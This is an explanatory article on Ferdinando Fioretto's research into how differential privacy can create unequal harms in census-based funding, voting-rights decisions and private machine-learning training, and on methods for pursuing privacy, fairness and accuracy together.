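# Ferdinando Fioretto on trustworthy AI and the trade-offs between privacy and fairness

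## Who Fioretto is, and the ideas his argument uses

Ferdinando Fioretto, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that techniques for protecting people's privacy in public statistics and AI systems can harm some groups more than others. He therefore thinks designers have to plan for privacy, fairness and accuracy together.

The warning about unequal harm is close to Fioretto's own wording. In the abstract of his November 2023 keynote, *Privacy and Fairness in Societal Systems*, he wrote that the leading privacy technique "may also induce biases and fairness issues in downstream decision processes". *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks*, a 2022 survey he wrote with Tran and two others, concluded that feeding privacy-protected data into the formulas commonly used for policy decisions "will necessarily introduce fairness issues". This stronger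 claim needs much more support. The advice to plan for all three goals together is a paraphrase of his position.

Fioretto was an assistant professor at Syracuse University from January 2020 to July 2023. In August 2023 he moved to Virginia, where he leads the Responsible AI for Science and Engineering (RAISE) lab. The lab studies how to make large AI models obey constraints such as physical laws and safety standards, for uses like power systems and protein design. It also studies how to make models and decision systems meet standards of safety, privacy and fairness. These two areas overlap because he and his co-authors often treat fairness as another constraint that a model has to satisfy.

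Fioretto's public statements on privacy and fairness date mainly from 2021 to 2024, and some are better documented than others. Only abstracts are available for his earliest talk on the unequal effects of privacy, Syracuse University's *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2021), and for a 2023 talk at UC San Diego. There is a video of a 2022 tutorial he gave with Claire McKay Bowen of the Urban Institute at FAccT, a computing conference. Slides exist for two talks from late 2024, including his *The Unintended Effects of Privacy in Decision and Learning* (2024). There are also university interviews from 2022 and a March 2024 essay for a general audience. For other talks, such as an August 2023 keynote on the societal effects of privacy, his CV gives only a title. The abstracts give results without deriving them, so most of the detail has to come from his papers, nearly all of which have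 co-authors.

### Differential privacy

Removing names from a dataset does not protect the people in it very well. The textbook chapter *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes the best-known demonstration. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, identified the governor of Massachusetts in a set of medical records without names. She bought the voter roll for Cambridge for $20 and matched it to the records by sex, zip code and date of birth.

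Exact totals leak information too. In the chapter's example, a company's 25 employees earn $500,000 on average. The company hires a 26th, Rick, and updates the published average to $505,000. Anyone can now calculate Rick's salary: 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000. Neither average alone reveals his salary. If the company had added a little random noise to both figures, nobody could tell whether the change came from Rick or from the noise.

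Differential privacy turns that blurring into a mathematical guarantee: a published result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. Let M be the procedure that produces the result, including the random numbers (noise) that it adds. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person, who is in one and missing from the other. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

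Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one person can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. At ε = 0, the result cannot depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. Many real systems use a slightly looser version, with a tiny allowance for failure on the right-hand side. The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 data, and Apple, Google and Meta also use it.

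Differential privacy limits only what others can learn from a person's participation. Suppose Rick smokes and joins a medical study in the 1950s. The study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and his insurer raises his premiums. Fioretto and colleagues do not count this as a privacy violation, because the study would have reached the same finding without him. The harms in Fioretto's argument also fall outside the guarantee. For example, a school district can lose money because of noise even if nobody learns anything about any pupil.

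The amount of noise a given ε requires depends on how much one person can change the result, which is called the sensitivity. If an agency publishes the number of children in each town, one child leaving changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The usual method draws noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, and sets its scale to the sensitivity divided by ε. The scale equals the average size of the error, so with ε = 0.1 the published count is too high or too low by an average of 1 / 0.1 = 10 children.

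A scale of 10 is just enough. The height of the Laplace curve changes by a factor of at most e^(1/10) for each step of 1 along the axis. If the true count drops from 20 to 19, the whole curve shifts by one step, so the likelihood of any published value rises or falls by a factor of at most e^0.1, which is exactly the limit in the definition.

The chance of an error of at least *a* is e^(−a/10), which puts 95% of errors within about 30 of the truth. For a small town and a large one, that works out as follows:

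| | True count of 20 | True count of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the error | 10 | 10 |
| Average error as a share of the count | 50% | 0.05% |
| Range for 95% of published values | −10 to 50 | 19,970 to 20,030 |
| Chance of a negative value | about 7% | practically zero |

The error would hardly matter for the large town, but it makes the small town's count nearly useless for planning a school. In one sense the agency has treated the towns alike, since both counts are off by the same number of children on average, and the errors would cancel out over many draws. Whether the harm is unequal depends on how the counts are used, particularly on the allocation rule, which is the fixed formula or cutoff that turns a count into money, seats or entitlements. If one group then loses more than another, that is a disparate impact, whether or not anyone intended it.

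Publishing more tables about the same children makes the problem worse, because the privacy losses add up. If an agency publishes ten such tables, each at ε = 0.1, the total privacy loss can reach 1. To keep the total at 0.1, it would have to publish each table at ε = 0.01, with noise of scale 100, which would hide a count of 20. The losses don't add up when the counts cover different children. Each child lives in only one town, so the agency can publish every town's count at ε = 0.1 and the total stays at 0.1.

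### Post-processing

Adding noise can give a town a count of −4 or 23.7 children. Agencies don't want to publish such counts, so they replace negative ones with zero and round the rest. Changes like these, made after the noise is added, are called post-processing.

Post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee, as long as it never uses the true data again. Informally, an attacker could round the noisy figures or run any other calculation on them, so the guarantee must already protect against this. In the chapter's proof, suppose the processed result lands in some set S. The noisy result must then have landed in the set of values that the processing sends to S. The definition already covers every set of noisy results, so the same inequality holds with the same ε.

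That proof does not cover accuracy. Laplace noise has no bias, meaning that its errors average out to zero, but replacing negative values with zero reduces only the errors that lower the count, so published counts are too high on average. If a town has no children, half the time the noise is negative and the agency publishes zero; the other half it publishes a positive number, 10 on average. The town's published count is therefore 5 too high on average. For noise of scale 10 and a true count *c*, the average gain is 5 × e^(−c/10). That is about 3 for a town with five children, 0.7 for a town with 20, and practically zero for a town with 20,000. Across a thousand towns with no children, the published counts would add up to about 5,000.

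Agencies often also want the towns to add up to a published total. The imaginary children then have to be subtracted from the towns with larger counts. Fioretto and colleagues note in their survey that forcing the figures to match a total makes the biases worse than replacing negatives alone. They also explain why agencies might still do it, which is that moving noisy figures to the nearest set of valid ones often reduces the overall error. A table can thus become more accurate overall while the counts for particular towns become biased in a predictable direction.

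### Accuracy and three kinds of fairness

The accuracy of a published statistic is how close it is to the true value. The accuracy of a classifier, a model that sorts people into categories such as "hire" and "reject", is usually the share of cases it gets right. Both measures are averages, so they can be good overall even when the result for a small group is bad.

Fairness has no single definition of this kind. Much of the research on privacy uses group fairness, a requirement that a system's errors or outcomes be similar across groups such as races or sexes. Two versions of it matter here:

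- Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group.
- Equality of opportunity requires the same rate of favourable decisions among the people in each group who merit one.

Equality of opportunity and demographic parity can easily conflict. Suppose ten people from group A and ten from group B apply for jobs, and six from A and two from B are qualified. An employer who hires exactly the eight qualified people makes no mistakes. Every qualified applicant gets a job, so equality of opportunity holds. But the employer hires 60% of group A and 20% of group B, so demographic parity fails.

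Now suppose the employer fills the same eight jobs with four people from each group. This satisfies demographic parity, but the employer has turned away two qualified As and hired two unqualified Bs. Qualified As had a 67% chance of a job, compared with 100% for qualified Bs, so equality of opportunity fails. Accuracy has dropped from 100% to 80%. The first policy may still be unfair, though. If only two Bs count as qualified because the test of qualification is itself skewed, a policy can satisfy equality of opportunity and still reproduce that skew. Checking for demographic parity would at least show the resulting gap in hiring rates.

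Privacy noise makes either requirement harder to check. An auditor needs to compare rates between groups, and for a small group the noise may be larger than the difference between the groups. In *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026) describe this as a basic difficulty with private data, because people have to rely on the data without being able to tell whether it is accurate or equitable. They propose unfairness measures that an analyst can compute under differential privacy. On several real datasets, these measures came close to their values without noise, so auditors can sometimes measure unfairness despite the noise.

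Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment, regardless of group. Formally, the distance between the outcomes for two people must be no greater than the distance between the people themselves. If qualification is all that counts, the employer's second policy breaks this rule, because it rejects two As who are just as qualified as the people it hires. The weakness of this definition is that somebody has to decide what counts when measuring the distance between two applicants, and according to the survey, such measures "may not be easy to design".

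Differential privacy is a form of individual fairness, as Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2012. The survey explains how the fairness condition becomes the privacy inequality. Two datasets replace the two people being compared, and the distance between them is ε times the number of records in which they differ. The distance between outcomes is the largest gap between the logarithms of their probabilities. Some researchers therefore think privacy and fairness support each other. But the "individuals" in this proof are whole datasets, and the proof doesn't limit how unevenly errors fall on the people inside them. The studies that find a conflict mostly use group fairness, which measures that unevenness.

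## Privacy protection and unequal harm in public decisions

Fioretto warns that an agency can add the same kind of noise to everyone's data and still harm some people more than others. In New Mexico State University's 2022 interview *NMSU alumnus gains international recognition for research on privacy and fairness*, he said his group had found that the errors from privacy mechanisms can "exacerbate the existing bias toward minorities". The article adds, in the reporter's words, that some school districts might receive substantially less money than they should.

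Fioretto's team won the 2022 Caspar Bowden PET Award, a prize for research on privacy technology, for a paper on this problem. Dunbar (2022) reports in *Professor Receives Award for Outstanding Research in Privacy Enhancing Technologies* that the judges praised the paper's theory and practical relevance. Fioretto said that his group was working with policymakers on when and how to adopt its solutions. Cuong Tran, his doctoral student and co-author, said the US government "might need to consider ethical consequences" when it uses differential privacy.

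Fioretto is more cautious in his other statements from this period. According to its abstract, his 2022 FAccT tutorial with Claire McKay Bowen would cover when privacy and fairness "may have aligned or contrasting goals". In his 2023 keynote abstract, Fioretto wrote that the resulting unfairness may affect people's health and well-being and is "currently poorly understood".

Put together, the argument has four premises:

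1. Agencies publish noisy data to protect confidentiality.
2. Allocation rules use the noisy data as if it were exact.
3. The same noise then causes larger errors in decisions about some places than about others.
4. The places that lose out may be home to groups that government already serves badly.

Few people would dispute that agencies need to protect people's data to some degree. US law requires the Census Bureau to keep answers confidential, and Fioretto notes in his 2024 slides that researchers could reconstruct the exact block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of 46% of the population from the 2010 census tables. The other three premises are easier to dispute.

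### How equal noise produces unequal payments

The main support for the argument is the prize-winning paper. Tran, Fioretto and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, define the bias of a decision about district *i* as

bias = E[P_i(noisy data)] − P_i(true data)

Here P_i is the allocation rule for that district and E is the average over all the noise the agency might draw. The noise is fair for a given rule if every district has the same bias. Otherwise, the unfairness is the largest difference in bias between any two districts.

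Linear rules pass this test. If a state pays $1,000 per poor child, noise of scale 10 is as likely to raise a district's count as to lower it, so every district's bias is zero. But the rule is fair only on average, because in any single release the typical error of $10,000 matters far more to a small district than to a large one.

When a rule is curved, the gains from overcounts and the losses from undercounts no longer cancel. The paper shows that the bias is then roughly half the rule's curvature (the sum of its second derivatives) times the variance of the noise. The bias differs between districts if the rule's curvature differs at their counts. If a state paid each district the square of its count in dollars, the curvature would be the same everywhere, and noise of scale 10 would add $200 to every district's average payment, which counts as fair. Fioretto therefore overstates the result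 when he rules out perfect fairness for "any non-linear function" in his slides. The paper's theorem allows exceptions, though real funding formulas are unlikely to be among them.

Title I, the federal programme for schools with many poor children, is one of the curved rules. It distributes about $6.5 billion in basic grants according to each district's share of the country's poor children, weighted by spending per pupil. Both the district's count and the national total are noisy, so each payment depends on a ratio of two noisy numbers.

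In a made-up example, a state divides $100 million among 1,000 districts with 100,000 poor children in total. One large district has 5,000 poor children and should get $5 million. Two hundred tiny districts have five each and should get $5,000 each. The rest have about 118 each. With noise of scale 10 and no post-processing, the paper's formula gives the large district about $100 too much on average, and districts of below-average size get slightly too little. This is unfair by the paper's definition, but nobody would notice it. The error grows with the square of the noise scale, so at scale 100 the large district would get about $10,000 too much on average.

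Post-processing matters much more here because it inflates small counts. A true count of 2 rises by about 4.1 on average, while a count of 100 hardly changes. Post-processing adds about three nonexistent children to each tiny district's count, or 600 in all, and the state has to divide the same budget among more children. The tiny districts get about $8,000 each instead of $5,000, while the large district loses about $30,000. The noise alone slightly favoured the large district, so post-processing reverses the direction of the harm.

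Tran and colleagues found the same pattern as in the second case when they simulated Title I for New York. Small districts typically got too much and large ones too little, by up to $42,000. In his lecture slides *Responsible AI*, Fioretto (2024) presents this result as true even without post-processing. But by the paper's formula, noise alone would favour large districts, so the pattern probably comes from replacing negative counts.

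The size of the harm also depends heavily on ε. The paper gives these average misallocations:

| Privacy loss (ε) | Noise scale | Average misallocation | Share of an average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | $43,281 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 100 | $4,328 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | $866 | 0.2% |

The last column assumes an average grant of about $395,000, which is $6.5 billion divided by the 16,441 districts in the paper's dataset. The noise in the top row is larger than many districts' count of poor children, and few agencies would publish data this noisy. In earlier measurements, published in *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data*, Pujol, Hay and colleagues (2019) also reported that noise may hurt some groups more than others when privacy is strict (small ε).

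Forcing counts to match a published total can also create differences in noise. In the lecture slides, Fioretto compares county counts in Arizona, which has 15 counties, and Texas, which has 254. After the adjustment, the noise has a variance of 186.67 in Arizona and 200.01 in Texas, and he warns that this gap of about 6.5% could affect allocations. The gap is tiny in terms of people, with a standard deviation of 13.7 people in Arizona and 14.1 in Texas.

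### Cutoffs and voting rights

Cutoffs are riskier than funding formulas, because a small error can make a place lose its whole entitlement. Suppose two districts qualify for a benefit, and noise of scale 10 is added to both of their figures. The district that is 2 above the cutoff falls below it about 41% of the time (½ × e^(−2/10)), while the district that is 30 above does so only 2.5% of the time.

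The paper's main example is the Voting Rights Act, which requires some local governments to provide ballots and other help in a minority language. In the paper's version of the rule, a county must meet two conditions:

- Residents with limited English number more than 10,000, or make up more than 5% of the relevant population.
- More than 1.31% of those residents have less than a fifth-grade education.

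Tran and colleagues tested the rule for Hispanic residents. They looked only at counties that should qualify, since a mistake there could keep people from voting. Error rates differed widely and were highest in counties close to a cutoff.

A county's size matters as well as its distance from the 5% cutoff. Loving County, Texas, has 4 people with limited English out of 80 (5%), and Union County, New Mexico, has 160 out of 3,305 (4.8%). Ten extra people would raise Loving County to 17.5% but Union County only to 5.1%, so the error in the percentage is much larger for the smaller county. The effect on the decision is the same, though, because both counties would go over the cutoff.

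When noisy data decide which counties get help, a rule that requires two conditions is hard on places that deserve it, while a rule that accepts either condition mostly wastes money on places that don't qualify. Suppose noise gets each condition wrong 10% of the time, independently. If a county has to meet both, one that does will be wrongly rejected 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²), while one that meets neither will be wrongly accepted only 1% of the time. If either condition is enough, a county that meets neither will be wrongly accepted 19% of the time, and one that meets both will be wrongly rejected 1% of the time.

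### Remedies that keep the same privacy

Several of the proposed remedies leave ε unchanged, which is a reason to doubt that privacy and fairness simply trade off. David Pujol and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, who worked on the 2019 measurements, have also disputed that view. Agencies can often reduce the unfairness by changing the allocation rule or the post-processing.

*Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck, 2021), the extended version of the prize-winning paper, proposes publishing a separate noisy national total for Title I and treating it as a fixed number. Each payment then depends linearly on the district's own count. In the paper's experiments, this removed the unfairness and left the overall error about the same. However, the total uses half of ε, which doubles the noise in the counts.

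Adding noise to the final payments instead of the counts also avoids bias, but the errors were usually too large for practical use. This method also doesn't suit a census, because the agency publishes one dataset for many purposes.

Fioretto and colleagues offer two fixes for post-processing. An agency can subtract a correction that is largest for the smallest counts, but choosing the best correction may require the true data, and they leave open how to do this privately. Alternatively, the government can increase the budget until no district loses on average. In the made-up state above, that would cost about $600,000, or 0.6% of the budget, which seems worthwhile if the alternative is years of argument over a new formula.

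Cutoffs are much harder to fix. The paper sorts counties into nine groups and replaces the voting rule in each group with a linear approximation learned from data. This sharply reduced unfairness within the groups. But a county that meets the legal test could then lose its Spanish ballots because a statistical model misclassified it, which would be difficult to defend in court.

An agency can measure the problem before publishing anything, whichever remedy it prefers. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research (2025) advises policymakers to simulate several noise levels before they deploy differential privacy.

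### How privacy noise compares with other errors

The strongest challenge to Fioretto's argument is that the official poverty estimates used for Title I already contain errors. *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy* (Steed et al., 2022) compared the effect of these errors with that of a hypothetical differentially private release. The existing errors misallocated far more money and particularly disadvantaged marginalized groups.

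Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"*, report that, under the original method, existing errors cost districts $1.058 billion in lost entitlements, and privacy noise at ε = 0.1 raises this loss by 4.8%. They criticize the statistics behind that estimate and try two alternatives. One gives almost the same result, while the other puts the loss from existing errors at $2.385 billion, with privacy noise adding only 1.8%. Steed, Acquisti and colleagues (2023) replied in *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy*, calling the proposal a "valuable improvement".

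So at this level of privacy, the noise adds roughly $44 million to $51 million to a loss of $1 billion to $2.4 billion. It can still do harm, because it adds to errors that already fall unequally. But allocation rules seem a better target for reform than privacy noise. Steed and colleagues found that policy reforms could reduce the unequal effects of both kinds of error, whereas removing the noise would address only the smaller one.

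Fioretto's later work is consistent with this. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024), which he wrote with Ko and others, first examines survey errors that arise before any noise is added. Conventional sampling can make estimates much less accurate for some ethnic groups than for others. The paper proposes a method for planning surveys like the American Community Survey, which begin with remote contact and then use interviewers in selected areas. The method looks for the cheapest plan that is likely to keep the error for every group below a set limit.

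The planner needs to know each group's approximate size, so the team tested what happens when those figures are noisy. The noise barely affected the survey's accuracy and made it somewhat fairer. Post-processing inflates small counts, and groups that look larger presumably get more attention in the sampling plan. The inflation that costs large school districts money can therefore help small ethnic groups, depending on how the agency uses the counts.

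It is fairer to compare differential privacy with older privacy methods than with perfect data. Before 2020, the Census Bureau swapped the records of some households between areas, and it was more likely to choose households that stood out from their neighbours. These would often have been minority families, so swapping could distort minority counts too. In *Child poverty by local school district*, Sojourner and Van Riper estimated the number of poor children in each district under differential privacy and under the earlier protection. The two estimates differed by 8.6% on average, which is a large gap, but some of it could be the older method's error.

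The Census Bureau's choices in 2020 also make some of the feared harms less likely. The Bureau published state population totals without noise, so differential privacy could not move seats in Congress from one state to another. For the data used to draw voting districts, it set a total ε of 19.61, far above the values in the Title I simulations. The Bureau spread this total over many tables and levels of geography, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, and small areas still received noticeable noise. Even so, the $42,000 figure does not represent money that a real district lost.

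### Who loses

The claim that minorities in particular lose out has the weakest support of the four premises. Tran and colleagues compare districts and counties, not racial groups. In their Title I simulation, large districts lose money. Many large American districts have a high share of Black and Hispanic pupils, so minority children may well lose money, but they don't calculate this. Rural minority communities in small districts might even gain.

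The voting example is closer to what Fioretto told his interviewer. If a county wrongly loses its Spanish ballots, the people harmed are by definition members of a language minority with limited English, a group that is already disadvantaged. How often this would happen depends on ε and on how many counties are close to a cutoff.

### When privacy hides the evidence of bias

Fioretto points to a second harm, that privacy protection can hide the data people need to detect bias. The usual cause is a restriction on collecting or sharing data, not added noise. US tax returns, for example, don't ask for the taxpayer's race. This protects people from having to disclose it, but leaves the tax agency with no direct way to check whether it audits Black taxpayers more often than white ones. Companies have a similar problem when their privacy rules keep technical teams from seeing customers' race or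 sex.

Differential privacy could help here because it lets an agency publish results by group without exposing individuals. Small groups are again the difficulty. Suppose a programme approves 60% of applicants from one group and 70% from everyone else. If the group has only 50 applicants, adding noise of scale 10 to the number of approvals shifts its approval rate by an average of 20 percentage points, twice the gap. With 5,000 applicants, the average shift is 0.2 points, and the gap is easy to see.

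## Designing for privacy, fairness and accuracy together

In an interview with New Mexico State University, Fioretto said that "the relationship between privacy, accuracy and fairness is complicated". Designers would have little need to plan for all three together if they could add privacy to an accurate and fair model without making it less accurate or less fair. So his advice to plan for them together depends on how often privacy and fairness conflict, and on whether training for both at once works better than dealing with them one after the other.

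### When the goals agree and when they conflict

Privacy and accuracy always conflict to some degree. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) traces this conflict to the statistician Tore Dalenius, who wanted published data to reveal nothing new about anyone. No useful dataset can meet that standard, because useful analysis always reveals something.

Privacy and fairness are sometimes compatible. Besides the link between differential privacy and individual fairness, the 2022 survey by Fioretto and colleagues describes a link to group fairness. An individually fair model also satisfies demographic parity if the data for different groups are similar enough. This is of limited help, since groups with similar data are the least likely to be treated differently. The survey also describes a private method of choosing candidates at random while favouring those with higher scores.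 Its choices can be fair if the averages and spreads of the groups' scores meet certain conditions.

The most sweeping claim of a conflict comes from Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*. They argued that differential privacy can make exactly equal error rates impossible, even for an algorithm that knows the whole population. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof: the classifier that was supposed to be unfair in fact approved every qualified person in both groups. Agarwal then proved a stronger result, which covers approximate fairness as well. It has three conditions:

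- The algorithm satisfies the strict form of differential privacy, with no allowance for failure. ε can be any finite number.
- Every classifier that the algorithm might produce is at least approximately fair.
- This holds for every possible population.

An algorithm that meets all three can only produce constant classifiers, which give everyone the same answer.

The proof relies on e^ε times zero being zero, so if an algorithm has any chance of producing a classifier from one dataset, it must have some chance of producing it from a slightly different one. A chain of small changes connects any two datasets, so a classifier that is possible for one population is possible for all of them and has to be fair for all of them. A lending model that rejects some applicants from group A and approves some from group B would be grossly unfair in a population where nearly all the rejected As would repay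 and nearly all the approved Bs would default. Only a constant classifier avoids this problem.

Real systems rarely meet these conditions. Private training usually includes a tiny allowance for failure, so the first step of the proof doesn't hold. Under the theorem, even a one-in-a-billion chance of producing an unfair classifier counts as a failure of fairness. Cummings and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that is private, useful and approximately fair with high probability.

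Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) offer better support for Fioretto's advice in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*. They found trade-offs that appear only when an algorithm has to be private, fair and accurate at once, so a designer who studied the goals in pairs would miss them. The trade-offs can be milder if the model is allowed to use people's group membership when making decisions, but US law forbids using race this way in consumer lending.

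### Why private training can hurt some groups more

A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Each training example produces a gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error on that example. Ordinary training averages the gradients and uses the result to adjust the parameters slightly. Private training first shrinks any gradient above a maximum size (clipping) and then adds noise to the total.

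In 2019 Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that private training reduced accuracy more for minority groups, and they suspected that group size was the cause. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, concluded that size may not be the main factor. They measured how much private training raises each group's average error score, or loss, compared with ordinary training, and split the increase into the parts due to clipping and to noise.

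Clipping mostly hurts groups with large gradients. Suppose 80% of examples pull a parameter up with a gradient of 0.5, while 20% pull it down with a gradient of 4, and the maximum size is 1:

| | Large group (80%) | Small group (20%) | Average pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before clipping | +0.5 | −4 | −0.4 |
| After clipping | +0.5 | −1 | +0.2 |

Clipping changes the direction of the step. It would have helped the small group, which had the most to gain, but now it helps the large group and makes the model worse for the small one. Clipping raises the small group's loss by 0.24 and lowers the large group's by 0.03, according to the main term in the paper's formula with a step size of 0.1.

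Gradients are large when the model makes big errors on a group, or when the group's data have unusually large values. Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which clipping is certain to hurt one group more than another, but the condition is very strict. To meet it in the example above, the small group's gradient would have to be about 20 instead of 4. The theorem therefore covers only extreme cases, and the evidence for ordinary ones comes from experiments.

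Noise hurts groups whose loss is sharply curved, meaning it rises quickly when the parameters move a little. The expected harm is roughly half the curvature times the variance of the noise, much as in the school funding formulas. Curvature is high for people near the decision boundary, where predictions are uncertain. For a simple classifier with two outcomes, it is about 25 times higher at a predicted probability of 50% than at 99%. Curvature also grows with the square of the size of the input values, so both clipping and noise can harm people with unusual data.

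Designers can't avoid both effects by changing the maximum gradient size. In the example, any maximum above 2 would keep the step pointing the right way, and a maximum of 4 would leave every gradient unchanged. But the noise has to grow with the maximum, so raising it from 1 to 4 makes the noise effect 16 times larger.

Tran and colleagues propose adding penalties to training that even out the causes of both effects across groups. On a dataset about bank customers, this shrank the gap between the groups and reduced the harm from privacy to each. However, the method slows training, and the designer has to choose how heavily to weight the penalties. The paper's definition of fairness is also narrow. It compares the private model with the ordinary one, so if the ordinary model served one group badly, a private model could be just as bad and still count as perfectly fair.

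### Training for fairness and privacy at once

Fioretto also uses the Lagrangian dual method, his main tool for joint training, on engineering problems. *Integrating Machine Learning and Optimization to Boost Decision Making* describes neural networks that quickly find good solutions to problems with strict rules, such as running a power grid as cheaply as possible. On average, the power grid network's plans came within 0.2% of the best solution's cost, compared with 2.4% for a network trained without penalties for breaking the grid's physical constraints.

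He wrote that paper for a 2022 early-career talk at IJCAI, a major AI conference. Its abstract, in IJCAI's *Early Career Spotlight Talks*, mentions neither privacy nor fairness. He discusses the two together only in a short passage near the end of the paper, where he writes that designers can combine the method with differential privacy in an algorithm that "encourages" fairness. The word "encourages" is accurate, because he also notes that such methods can't yet guarantee that a model will satisfy its constraints.

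Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2020), in *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning*, give the details. Training works as follows:

1. Write the fairness requirement as a gap that should be zero. For demographic parity, this is the difference between a group's average prediction and everyone's average.
2. Multiply the gap by a penalty and add it to the model's loss.
3. Update the model on small batches of examples to reduce the total. Clip the gradients for the group averages and add noise, because this part of the calculation uses people's group membership.
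4. After each pass through the data, measure the gap again, with clipping and noise, and raise the penalty in proportion to it, up to a cap.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of passes while keeping track of the total privacy loss.

If a group's average prediction is 0.5 and the average for everyone is 0.6, the gap is 0.1. With a step size of 10, the penalty rises by about 1 after each pass until the gap starts to close. The penalty update has to be private too, since a penalty based on the exact gap could reveal which group someone belongs to.

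The amount of noise depends on the size of the smallest group. With the paper's settings, one person changing groups can shift the measured gaps by at most 0.008 if the smallest group has 893 members, and by up to 0.14 if it has 50. The method is therefore least precise for datasets with very small groups, where it may be most needed.

The privacy guarantee here is weaker than usual because it protects only people's group membership, not the rest of each record, such as their income or criminal history.

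The main experiment used three datasets: *Income* (does someone earn over $50,000?), *Compas* (will a defendant reoffend within two years?) and *Bank* (will a customer open a term deposit?). The groups were men and women in the first two datasets and age groups in *Bank*, where the team divided the ages in three ways. The team tested each of these five versions against three fairness requirements, making 15 cases, with ε = 1. One of the requirements was equalized odds, which requires the groups to receive favourable decisions at equal rates, both among people who merit one and among those who don't.

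The team compared their method with an ordinary model and with an earlier private method, which randomly changes some people's group labels and then trains a fair model on the result. The table gives accuracy, followed by the fairness gap, for four of the cases:

| Dataset and requirement | Ordinary model | Noisy labels, then fair training | Lagrangian dual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Income*, demographic parity | 84.8%, 0.181 | 79.2%, 0.063 | 79.9%, 0.019 |
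| *Bank* (two age groups), demographic parity | 80.0%, 0.299 | 78.4%, 0.131 | 79.3%, 0.126 |
| *Compas*, demographic parity | 68.3%, 0.121 | 66.4%, 0.092 | 66.7%, 0.098 |
| *Bank* (five age groups), equalized odds | 80.7%, 0.271 | 80.0%, 0.400 | 82.3%, 0.297 |

The Lagrangian dual method was fairer than the ordinary model in 12 of the 15 cases and less fair in three. Its largest loss of accuracy was 6.6 percentage points. It beat the noisy-label method on 27 of 30 scores for accuracy and fairness, though some of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

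That comparison is the paper's closest test of joint training against a method that handles privacy first and fairness afterwards. Joint training does better, but the two methods don't offer the same protection. Randomly changing the labels can hide people's groups even from whoever trains the model, while the Lagrangian dual method needs the true labels.

The team also found that weakening privacy by raising ε made the models fairer but slightly less accurate, because less noise let the fairness constraint work more precisely. So a designer who relaxes privacy to improve accuracy may end up with a less accurate model.

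Later methods depend less on joint training. SF-PATE (2023), by Cuong Tran, Fioretto and two others, builds on PATE, a privacy method in which many "teacher" models learn from separate parts of the data and vote on how to label new examples. The designer adds noise to the votes, and a "student" model then learns from them. Each person's data affects only one teacher, so it can change only one vote. SF-PATE lets designers use existing fair models that weren't built for privacy, and it works for very large neural networks. This suggests that designers can sometimes address fairness first and add privacy later, as long as the privacy method preserves fairness.

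At each step, *FairDP* (Khang Tran, Fioretto and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate copy of the model on each group, with clipping and noise, and then averages the copies with equal weight. In the earlier example, the average pull after clipping would be (0.5 − 1) / 2 = −0.25, so the step would again go in the direction that helps the small group. The team reports that FairDP improved fairness measures by more than 65% on average compared with existing methods, while performance fell by less than 4%.

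FairDP also certifies a limit on how unfair the model can be. Adding noise lowers this limit because a model that makes random decisions treats all groups alike. With fairly ordinary settings (two groups, batches of 100 from each, a step size of 0.1, and a cap of 1 on gradients and on the weights of the final layer), the worst-case formula allows a gap of nearly 100%, so it guarantees nothing useful. FairDP therefore also estimates a tighter limit from the training data, assuming that future cases will resemble that data.

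### Whether joint training is necessary

Mangold and co-authors (2023) proved that differential privacy has a bounded effect on group fairness. As the training set grows, a private model's fairness approaches that of the same model trained without privacy, and the effect is smaller when the model predicts with a wide confidence margin. Tran and colleagues object in the FairDP paper that this result isn't enough to explain how privacy and fairness are related. That's true, but a designer with plenty of data may not need a full explanation.

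Fioretto's theory also suggests that more data reduces unfairness. In the simplest case in the 2021 paper, the designer trains a model normally and then adds noise once to the finished parameters. The amount of noise needed is inversely proportional to the number of examples, and the unfairness depends on the square of the noise. With ten times as much data and the same ε, the unfairness should fall to about a hundredth.

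Better tuning can also help. *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (2023) compared private and ordinary models after choosing the best design for each. Gaps between groups shrank or barely changed in the private models more often than they grew. The disparities attributed to privacy in many earlier comparisons may therefore have come from poorly chosen models. *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness* (2023) found slightly better fairness with a different technique from private training, in which people add noise to their own data before sharing it.

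Berrada and co-authors (2023) tested image classifiers that had learned from other data before private training began. The private models came within a few percentage points of the best ordinary ones on four datasets. On the two datasets of medical images, the private models showed no larger gaps between demographic groups than ordinary models did.

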